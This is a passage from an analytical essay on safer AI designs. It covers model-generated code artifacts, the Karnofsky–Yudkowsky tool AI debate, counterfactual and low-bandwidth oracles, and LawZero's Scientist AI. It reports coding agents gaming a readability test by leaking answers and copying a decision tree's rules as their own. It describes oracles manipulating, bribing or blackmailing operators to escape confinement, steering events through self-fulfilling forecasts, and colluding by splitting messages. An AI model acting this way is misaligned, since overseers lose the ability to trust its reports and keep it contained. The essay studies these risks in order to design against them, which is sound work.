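The security stage was weaker, catching 15 of 20 deliberately unsafe programs in a separate test. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company that automates workflows, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

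*Metadata-Driven AI* describes a design in which the generator receives a description of the data instead of the full dataset. One example uses 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. Software sends the generator a question about which species cause the most expensive damage, along with a 4-kilobyte description of the table that includes column names, ranges and some sample values. The generator returns a short program, which runs on the user's own computer and calculates that 190 strikes by Canada geese caused $15.4 million in damage. The user can read the program, save it and run it on next year's reports.

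An open model with 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop, wrote correct programs every time in a benchmark of three tasks, each tried three times. The benchmark is too small to establish much, but the result is consistent with CLIPPER's results for small models.

Stored code can fail when the layout or meaning of its input data changes, a problem that a model reading the data each time may avoid. If someone renames a column, the saved program stops with an error. If the airports start reporting costs in thousands of dollars, the program keeps running and gives answers that are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Software could compare each new file with the description of the old one and warn about changes, but nobody has yet evaluated how well this works. It would miss some changes, such as a new meaning for an old status code.

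### Where a model goes back in

Trooskens and colleagues ran their second test on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. A program that searched the text for fixed patterns, without using a model, extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. It found 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of currency amounts. The language model on its own extracted 80.0% of the key fields, a gap of about 60 percentage points (the paper's text wrongly gives the gap as 80).

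The next version added bounded calls to a language model, using prompts that the generator fixed at design time. The model read each invoice and returned the requested fields, and ordinary code did everything else. This version also extracted 80.0% of the key fields. On the individual lines of an invoice, such as "12 boxes of gloves", it reached 80.4%, compared with 74.5% for the model alone and 59.7% for pure code.

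The code could take over the whole sequence of steps with no loss of accuracy, provided that a model still did the reading. The model can't email the supplier or approve a payment, because the program never uses its answer to trigger those actions. It can still misread a total, and the program will accept a wrong amount in the right format because it checks only the format.

Plain code may be able to exceed 20.3%, since that result came from one set of patterns that had to handle hundreds of layouts. A wealth-management firm described in *Metadata-Driven AI* avoids this problem by having a model write a separate program for each bank whose statements it processes. An administrator loads one sample statement, points out mistakes in plain language, and usually has a working program after two to four requests. The program then processes later statements in that layout without the model. The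 model processes statements itself only as a fallback, when a bank has no program yet.

The bank programs must find rows by structure rather than keywords. A program that skipped every row containing the word "total" would lose any shares in the company TotalEnergies, and a smaller generator kept writing such rules. The firm's software checks whether quantity times price matches the stated value, and a person compares each account's sum with the printed total before accepting it. The study gives no accuracy figures for the extraction, so nobody can compare it directly with the invoice test.

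Kumar and colleagues did measure something similar with CLIPPER, which wrote Python functions to extract ten kinds of value, such as age, sodium level and heart rate, from patients' notes. The functions found 91.4% of the values they were supposed to find, and 96.1% of the values they returned were correct. Their combined F1 score was 93.7, compared with 95.3 for patterns that the researchers had written with the help of a frontier model. The notes are free text, so plain code can extract facts from ordinary writing when the facts appear in fairly standard phrases and the generator has labelled examples to work from.

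These functions also return nothing when no rule matches, so a workflow could pass only the unmatched notes to a model or a clerk. But neither would receive the notes from which a rule extracted a wrong value.

### How readable the results are

The LeaPR chess models are among the hardest of these artifacts to read. A model can use up to 50,000 lines of feature code, which would take about 14 hours to read at one line per second. The reader would then have to follow a forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 tests deep. A single prediction may therefore depend on as many as 25,000 tests, far more than Kellogg thought he could follow.

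Because a reader can understand each feature, errors are easier to diagnose. Poesia and Sampaio trained a model to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. It correctly classified every land bird shown against land, but only 84% of those shown against water. They analysed one of its mistakes with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Two of the top three features were described as measuring vegetation, so the model was relying on the background. It also had features for the bird's colours but did not use them.

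This is better than the flower prototype, where a detector labelled "petal" might respond to white patches. Here someone who doubts the word "vegetation" can read the function and find that it counts greenish pixels. But SHAP found the relevant functions, and it shows only which features mattered for the examples it is run on. It can't provide the assurance in Skalse's homeopathy example, which comes from checking every rule.

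CLIPPER's predictors are far easier to inspect. The median program for the tables had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings and the amount of data. The programs for patients' notes had a median of about 80 lines for each kind of value.

The workflow code falls somewhere in between. Trooskens and colleagues measured its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a piece of code. A function with no branches scores 1, and each "if" adds 1. The generated code averaged 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people, so a reviewer would have about three times as many routes to think through.

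In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how readable a predictor is, using a language model as the reader. The reader receives only the predictor's printed form, for example *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01. It then answers questions such as what the predictor gives when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (here, 5.97), which input matters most, or what input would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of questions that the reader gets right.

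Singh and colleagues had coding agents repeatedly redesign predictors for tables of data, aiming for both accuracy and readability. The agents could see 43 of the 200 questions, and the other 157 were used for the final scores. They ranked all 483 predictors for accuracy on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, a very accurate neural network, had an average rank of 0.16 and a readability score of 17%. One of the new predictors, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate, with a rank of 0.19, and scored 71% for readability. Ordinary linear regression was about as readable, at 69%, but much less accurate.

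HingeEBM is less readable than it looks, because the equation it prints is a simplified version of the predictor that actually runs. Singh and colleagues examined ten new predictors closely, and eight had a display designed separately from the predictor in this way. Skalse's argument depends on people checking the same program that produces the answers. Someone who checked HingeEBM's equation could miss whatever the simplification leaves out.

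The measure is also imperfect. Some agents wrote the answers to the 43 visible questions into the printed text, although their instructions forbade it, and those predictors did much worse on the hidden questions. HingeEBM scored only 50% with a stricter language model, partly because the original reader had sometimes guessed correctly when the information was missing. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people find the new predictors readable.

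Even when rules are short and accurate, a reader can't tell from them how the generator found them. Kumar and colleagues gave coding agents whole prediction tasks and required short if-then rules as the result. In 10 of 24 runs, the most successful agent downloaded standard machine-learning software, and in one of these it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's tests as its own rules. When the researchers repeated the experiment and banned this, the agent's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were as easy to check as any others, but they made the model look better at writing rules from its own knowledge than it was.

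### Which tasks artifacts cover now

Plain code written by a model now handles calculations on tables, requests with a fixed set of valid responses, and documents that keep the same layout. It can also make predictions from tables about as well as older readable methods, and sometimes better. In these tasks, the inputs have a stable form and someone can supply correct answers to test against. Some of these programs are already in commercial use. One product uses a generated program to estimate how much roof and parking space companies have for solar panels, and can process hundreds of companies without calling a model.

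People sometimes choose an artifact because they don't trust a model to do the job. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident that involved AI agents. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting the messages of the agents in the incident. They didn't have a model sort the messages directly because models had tended to describe those agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

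Workflows still need a model when the inputs vary too much for fixed rules. The model might read an invoice in a bounded call, or handle a bank that has no program yet. *Metadata-Driven AI* says that a stored program alone can't do tasks such as summarising free text or judging the tone of a message, and suggests running a local model on the fields that need it. Trooskens and colleagues think nearly all real business workflows mix code with bounded model calls, and they regard this as the normal case.

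They recommend an agent when nobody can lay out the steps in advance and the system has to discover them as it works. Running a company, the example Skalse was unsure about, is such a task, and none of these trials included one.

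## Tool AI: systems that recommend and leave the acting to people

Nobody can write out every step of running a company in advance, but a tool AI could still work out good decisions and show them to the person in charge.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, a charity. Karnofsky (2012) gave the full argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend the charity to donors. The institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, a superhuman agent whose utility function matched human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this one would have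 to work the first time. He thought tools would be safer than even a carefully designed agent.

### Display or execute

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given an existing set of data *D*. An agent then executes *A*. A tool instead displays a summary that includes what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions would also give a high *P*.

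For Google Maps, *P* might combine distance and likely traffic. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another. Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

The safety argument is that a tool ranks actions by *P* but doesn't choose its display according to how much the display would raise *P*. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but it wouldn't choose what to display in order to deceive anyone. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software keeps calculation and execution separate, so programmers could leave out the instructions to execute.

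He also anticipated the objection that a system may need to act to collect data. He replied that a tool would treat *D* as fixed, apart from a few safe ways of looking things up, and would recommend that people collect any further data. People could drop parts of their review once experience showed that the tool's recommendations worked as intended. Another objection was that a very capable AI would have to improve itself, which would turn it into an agent. Karnofsky replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

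### What the planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered for the institute. He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but says little about how the program would work. In the exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the best one. Yudkowsky found four parts in it that nobody knew how to build:

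- a part that understands what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts what actions will cause
- a planner that finds good plans without trying every possibility
- a part that explains the chosen plan to the user

An agent needs the first three as well, so developers of either system could make many of the same mistakes.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planner might have to do. A computer can calculate where any series of turns leads, but it can't try them all. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on humanity's best solutions would need to do this kind of research itself, including writing and running its own code.

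This makes Karnofsky's first step much less passive than it sounds, because the planner would take a long series of actions inside the computer before it displayed anything. A rule about displaying the final plan doesn't limit what the planner's experimental programs can reach, so developers would need to add a separate safeguard to do that.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for human approval. People notice programs that make suggestions because those are the programs they deal with directly.

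### Whether people can judge the plans

Yudkowsky gives two examples of recommendations that are hard for people to check. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. His other example is a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. Nobody could confirm just by thinking that the protein would fold into the right shape. Skalse later made the same point about trusting recommended chess moves.

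People can sometimes test a plan they don't understand. For example, biologists could make the recommended protein and try it on cells, which would expose many bad recommendations. But people can't run such a test on a plan that can be carried out only once, such as reorganising a country's banks.

Developers might therefore require the planner to produce plans that people understand. Yudkowsky thought this could create a new problem, because the system would then optimise its explanations for their effect on people. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. Oracles raise the same problem of [manipulation through answers](#).

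Karnofsky's design avoids this if the display follows a fixed procedure. A commenter suggested avoiding it instead by having the system plan for an imaginary user who obeys every instruction. Persuasion would then be useless, since plain instructions would always work. The real user would still have to judge whether the instructions were good.

### What a summary leaves out

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal that used AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every program that might explain its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but its equations gave the two sides something definite to discuss.

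In Karnofsky's version, the program would calculate the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Fixed procedures would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of this process only after the program had repeatedly produced good policies. Karnofsky thought this approach was safer than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

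Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only have goals about its own inputs and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. It might also represent the world in a way that no simple procedure could translate into terms people understand.

His most practical objection was about how the tool would summarize a plan's effects. When people ask what effects a plan will have, they mean the effects they care about. Suppose a plan would free up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A system that doesn't know people value music might not mention this. Listing every effect wouldn't help, because nobody could finish reading the list. This problem can arise even if the tool has no hidden goal or motive to deceive people.

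Karnofsky answered that programmers had dealt with this sort of difficulty before. He couldn't follow the internal calculations of Google Maps either, but he could get the information he needed from the map. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful comparison. He pointed to the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good displays for understanding it, but he hadn't checked.

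Neither of them could test this on a general planner, because none existed. A route is an easy case, since drivers already know they care about time, distance and tolls, and a map can show all three. A plan for a company is a harder case, because it could have an important effect that nobody thought to ask about.

Yudkowsky also wanted programmers to be able to understand parts of his own AI. He expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and said his plans might fail because of it.

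Karnofsky had guessed that experts had good reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He later concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that no field had the relevant expertise. This removed the apparent expert support for his argument but did not show that the distinction was wrong.

When members of an online forum revisited the dispute in 2023, one thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models had become more general than supporters of tool AI expected but were still hardly agents. Developers have since made many agents by adding software that carries out a model's plans. If calculation and execution are as separate as Karnofsky thought, their separation also makes it easy to [turn a tool into an agent](#).

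### Newer definitions based on control

Recent supporters of tool AI allow a tool to act on its own within limits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He defines tool AI as AI that lacks this combination and that people can control to a degree that matches its power. The auction bot is a tool by this definition, but Karnofsky's scheme would class it as an agent because it executes its own bids.

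Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, doesn't think all tools are safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can hurt people, but only the tiger is dangerous by nature. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management.

Aguirre has two requirements for human control. People must be closely involved in what a system does and make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developers must give a numerical probability of failure and justify it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the average time between failures. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will provide some of these guarantees, but so far they work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

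Developers could also combine several limited systems with ordinary software. Some parts might be unreadable, but none would come close to AGI on its own, and people would monitor how the parts worked together. The combination would be general and highly capable, so the guarantee would have to cover all of it.

Tegmark goes further and counts a system as tool AI only if its developers can show quantitatively that people can control it. Under his proposal, regulators would prohibit the release of any other AI system, and companies would have to provide the evidence of control, as makers of aircraft and medicines must do for safety.

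One reader objected that Tegmark's definition doesn't match what people normally mean by a tool. A hammer does nothing on its own, but an independent agent could meet the definition if people could control it. The reader thought "tool AI" had become another name for safe AI, with too little detail about how to build it. The criticism is fair, because Karnofsky describes a design that a programmer could try to follow, while Tegmark sets a standard that many different designs could meet.

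A second reader pointed out that people could use a perfectly controllable assistant to write the code for an uncontrollable system. Tegmark agreed that sensible standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants of this power and allow more limited ones.

Advocates of tool AI have continued to emphasize control in 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans, calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". Its principles require that people have the authority and ability to understand, guide and override AI systems, and that powerful systems have an off-switch. People may still choose to delegate decisions to AI. Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people can control them. In a May podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*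 (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre argued for tools built for particular purposes, with access limits, legal liability and safeguards outside the AI itself.

It is unclear how many people would give up agents for good. Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, published a scenario of a future built on tool AI and reported that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. A commenter replied that in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents. That option implied a permanent ban, which may explain much of the difference. One of the scenario's creators said the experts mostly saw tool AI as a temporary solution that would leave time to prepare for AGI.

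### Reading a rule and judging each answer

An invoice program that approves payments overnight carries out its own decisions, so by Karnofsky's test it is less of a tool than a frontier model that only gives advice. But the program doesn't search for the action that maximises anything. It follows rules that people approved earlier and treats each invoice separately. A tool's calculation similarly ends once it has displayed an answer, so neither the invoice program nor a tool normally has a persistent goal.

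Karnofsky's two steps fit the way developers obtain such a program. The generator works out a program and displays it, and people decide whether to run it. They decide once, at design time, about a rule that will cover thousands of cases. The AIXI proposal is very similar, since people would read a policy and then carry it out without AIXI. Similarly, the Rubik's Cube researchers couldn't find 20-move solutions in their heads, but they could write a program to find them.

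Yudkowsky's worry about translation is less serious for artifacts. A tool has to describe its plan in words, and people must trust the description. With ordinary code, people can read the same instructions that the computer runs, although predictors such as HingeEBM lose this advantage by printing a simplified equation. Readers must still work out the code's consequences, so the music example applies here too. A reviewer might approve a line that deletes all files older than five years without realising that some of them are music.

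Reviewing a program can take far less work than judging every recommendation a tool makes. Suppose a company receives 5,000 invoices a month. A clerk who spends one minute on each of the tool's recommendations needs about 83 hours every month, and may soon start approving them without much thought. If three programmers each spend two eight-hour days reviewing a program that processes the invoices, they need 48 hours, plus more time whenever someone changes it.

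Reviewing the rule can also exclude some mistakes altogether, as with Skalse's ban on homeopathy, whereas a clerk who has seen 10,000 good recommendations from a tool still can't be sure the next one will be good.

On the other hand, the clerk may know something the rules don't cover, such as that a supplier went bankrupt yesterday. The clerk can also reject one bad recommendation without affecting the others, while a faulty rule makes the same mistake on every matching invoice until someone notices. Reviewing the code in advance works best when future cases resemble the ones the reviewers had in mind.

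Judging a tool's answers one at a time can miss effects that appear only when many people follow those answers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply noted that if enough drivers use Google Maps, its suggestions shape a city's traffic. Each driver may see a sensible route but not that the app is sending thousands of cars past the same school. Someone who could read the routing rule could ask beforehand what would happen if everyone followed it.

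The two proposals also leave different systems in use. A general tool AI may still be a frontier model, which can answer a question about how to build something dangerous, while the invoice program can't answer questions at all. The invoice program also counts as a tool under Aguirre's definition, because it is autonomous but neither general nor highly capable. An AGI written in plain code would not count as a tool, even if its code were easy to read.

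Developers can also build an artifact that only gives advice. CLIPPER's rules for predicting which customers will leave a phone company could give a manager a list of those customers, and the manager would decide whom to offer a discount. The manager could read all the rules beforehand and still reject individual suggestions. Reviewing the list takes more staff time than letting the program send the offers, so this approach makes most sense when decisions are few or mistakes are expensive.

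## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

Karnofsky's tool AI displays its results through a fixed procedure, so it doesn't choose its words for their effect on the reader. An oracle composes its own answers and could word them to influence the reader, so restricting it to answering questions protects people less than it seems to.

### How answers affect the world

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle is perfectly confined and can affect the world only through its answers. They point out that a capable oracle might still use those answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. In informal role-plays, with one person as the oracle and another as the supervisor who must keep it confined, the oracle players talked their way out surprisingly often.

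The danger comes from rewarding a system for what happens after people read its answer, not from influence alone, since every useful answer changes what its reader does. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts of a company's share price. The oracle can score well by learning about the company, or by forecasting a price of zero if that forecast scares off so many investors and customers that the company goes bankrupt.

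Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this model always gives an answer that leads to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions, reasoning that a design that works in the hardest case will also work for weaker systems.

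### The counterfactual oracle

If operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it could gain nothing by manipulating them. It would also gain nothing by being right. The counterfactual oracle gets around this by occasionally erasing an answer and scoring it in secret:

1. Someone asks for a quantity *F* that software can look up later, such as a share price in three months.
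2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the accuracy score. The score has to favour honest estimates, as −(*F* − *o*)² does. For example, if the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 loses 25 points either way, while an answer of 10 loses 0 or 100 points, an average of 50.

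Because *I* is 0 whenever people read the answer, only the erased cases affect the total. In those cases nobody sees *o*, so *o* can't change *F*. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the forecast. A message that tricked the staff into releasing the oracle would earn no reward, because the reward is fixed at 0 whenever the staff could read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because it was predicting what profits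 would be if nobody read them.

A forecaster rewarded for its published results would learn to forecast 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, and it would have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8, but the design removes the reward for choosing an answer because of its influence.

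### The cost of erasing 1 answer in 100

An erasure chance of 1 in 100 divides every answer's expected score by 100, so the best answer stays the same. The drawbacks are that the oracle learns slowly and some answers are lost. Suppose a firm asks 20 questions every working day, or about 5,000 a year, about prices three months ahead. It would lose one answer roughly every five working days and get 50 scored answers a year, each scored three months after the question was asked. Collecting 1,000 scored answers would take 20 years. Erasing 1 in 10 would cut this to two years, but the firm would lose two answers a day.

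The firm also has to go without each erased answer. If its staff respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's most accurate answer becomes a forecast of a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would refrain from asking again. People want answers to all their questions, so they would probably rephrase the question, and the scores would then come from a world that the oracle had already influenced.

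The design also limits what people can ask, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer even though nobody has acted on it. A question about whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. A hospital that asked about 500 treatments would have to commit to trials of about five of them, chosen at random.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

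Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design only lets the oracle pick from a list of harmless answers written by developers, so it can't send a message that would lead to its release. A choice among 1,024 answers carries 10 bits of information, the same as ten yes-or-no answers. Ordinary text files use 8 bits for a single letter, so 10 bits are too few for an argument or a piece of software.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest deciding how long the list can be by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and staying below it. Nobody knows that length, and it depends on the question. A one-bit answer could do enormous harm if a government asked whether a warning of incoming missiles was real.

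People read all of this oracle's answers, and its reward depends on what happens next, so it can still increase its reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. If investors ask which of 1,024 shares will rise most this week, naming a share may make it rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

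An advantage of this design is that people can judge the results themselves. For example, a charity could ask which research project to fund, then fund both the suggested project and one chosen at random. After a year it would reward the oracle according to how much better the suggested project had done, even if that judgement was subjective. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for more questions like this that suited either design. It acknowledged that keeping the oracle safe means users can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify their terms.

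Developers must settle an oracle's reward for each question before asking the next. Otherwise the oracle could earn more by spreading a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers, such as 1,000 bits over 100 answers of 10 bits each. Several oracles could also split a message between them. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. There is no problem if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released. Drexler thinks developers can easily avoid such collusion, and that they can optimise advice without optimising it to win people's acceptance.

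### What training leaves undecided

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a reward and assume that the oracle maximises it. But training produces a system that did well on its examples, and very different systems can do equally well on them. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on records of past events, which its forecasts couldn't have affected because it didn't exist yet. This training could produce an oracle that forecasts what would happen if it said nothing, or one that works out the effect of its forecast and picks a forecast that will come true. Both get the same training score, and they behave differently only after release.

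Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People would buy if it forecast a rise and sell if it forecast a fall, so either forecast would make itself correct. An oracle that takes account of its own effects therefore needs some way to choose between the two, and it might choose whichever future is easiest to predict. Rubi and Johannes find this alarming because life is chaotic, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead.

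Some researchers call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects. They think such an oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they did not know how to train one. Erasure helps because the oracle then learns from current events instead of old records, but erasure works less well when there are several oracles.

Suppose two firms each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about the company that would have earned 6. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer but investors will read the other's. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. The second should then forecast 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising until both converge on 10.5. This is the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent, and it occurs even though both oracles follow their rules. To avoid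 it, the oracles would have to predict a world without oracles, and nobody can collect scored examples from such a world.

### Messages from other systems

An accurate oracle with no aims of its own could still pass on a message from a dangerous system. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message from the near future. If the answer was erased, people would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, with new scientific results or warnings of disasters. Otherwise, they would read the oracle's prediction of that message.

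The entrant also saw that a hostile AI might take control during the week after an erasure and write the message itself. An accurate prediction would then bring its words into a world where it hadn't yet taken control. People might also link many one-week predictions into a chain that reached years ahead, which would give a later hostile AI the same opportunity. Others in the discussion worked out a partial remedy in which people stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an answer that looks *N* days ahead is erased. This breaks the chain but doesn't protect the first week.

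A short list of answers leaves little room for such a message, but a milder version of the problem remains. If a hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle gets more reward by recommending an option that wouldn't lead people to stop that AI.

Another entry proposed asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. Repeating these steps creates an agent, although the oracle itself still only answers questions.

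### Scientist AI: facts and claims

Most work on oracles tries to contain a system that may already have goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, an attempt to train a system that never acquires any. It is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI limits goal-directedness and affordances, which correspond roughly to persistent goals and deployed autonomy.

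Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability someone would reach by starting with a wide range of explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then shifting weight toward those that best fit the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for questions about the whole world, so the Predictor approximates it.

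Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, which is full of people flattering, bargaining and trying to survive. Bengio and colleagues worry that the models pick up these drives by imitation. They propose labeling every training record as either a fact or a claim. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, the statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward is recorded as something the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025, so the record is true even though the statement is false.

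The truth of the claim itself is a separate unknown with its own probability. During training, the system must consider that somebody may have made a claim because it is true. The Flat Earth claim fits badly with the rest of the data, so its probability should end up near zero. A user's question is also put in the form reserved for facts, so it asks what is true rather than what people would say.

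The design depends heavily on the software that sorts the records. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must achieve but don't give a finished method. They also assume that the factual form will keep its meaning on subjects where nearly every record is a claim, such as other people's intentions. They propose testing this by asking about the same thing in both forms and checking whether paraphrases and translations get consistent answers. The Predictor is supposed to learn only from labelled data, so developers can't save money by starting from an existing language model.

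### Consequence-invariance

Labelling the data removes the incentive to imitate people, but an accurate predictor might still learn to steer events towards its predictions. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the results. The player could forecast that Brazil will lose, and then play badly.

Consequence-invariance is the requirement that a training signal never depend on what a system's outputs cause in the world. Developers may correct the Predictor when its outputs don't match a fixed set of data, but they may not reward it for answers that users like. Nor may they try out several versions on the public and keep the one with the best record, because that version might have won by making its own forecasts come true. The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of an answer, including one of its own, but those effects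 never feed back into its training.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance of that step, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward position +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Because these forecasts would all be correct, no test of accuracy would reveal the steering.

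The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Nothing in the starting information distinguishes right from left, so an invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts for mirror-image situations. If it forecasts 75% at position +4, it must forecast 25% at −4. It can't steer toward +10, because that would require 75% at both positions. But it could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this limit and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has.

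They also require the training process to be symmetric, but don't require this of every Predictor it produces. A half-trained Predictor can make lopsided errors, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm from a system's answers that its training was symmetric.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, choose among them. The scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as publishing the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. The same applies to any searching, planning or tool use. The whole system may be an agent, but its agency is in code that people can read. For the stock market, a programmer would have to specify in the code whether to publish the forecast of a rise or of a fall. Rubi and Johannes had hoped that oracles would spare people from specifying which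 future is better. With the scaffold, people must still specify this, but others can see the decision and object to it.

### Withholding risky answers

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if people see the answer and the probability if they don't. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

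In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

The scaffold measures the added risk as a difference in log-odds. LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the answer is withheld, but suppose it is 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9 without the answer and 3 to 7 with it. Giving the answer multiplies the odds by about 3.9, which is a log-odds difference of about 1.35 (the natural logarithm of 3.9). The scaffold would withhold the answer under any limit up to that value. A rise from 1 in a million to 3.9 in a million counts just as much on this scale, so the rule can be strict about rare disasters. However, the calculation treats every probability below a chosen floor as equal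 to the floor, so the rule is strict about these disasters only if designers set the floor low enough.

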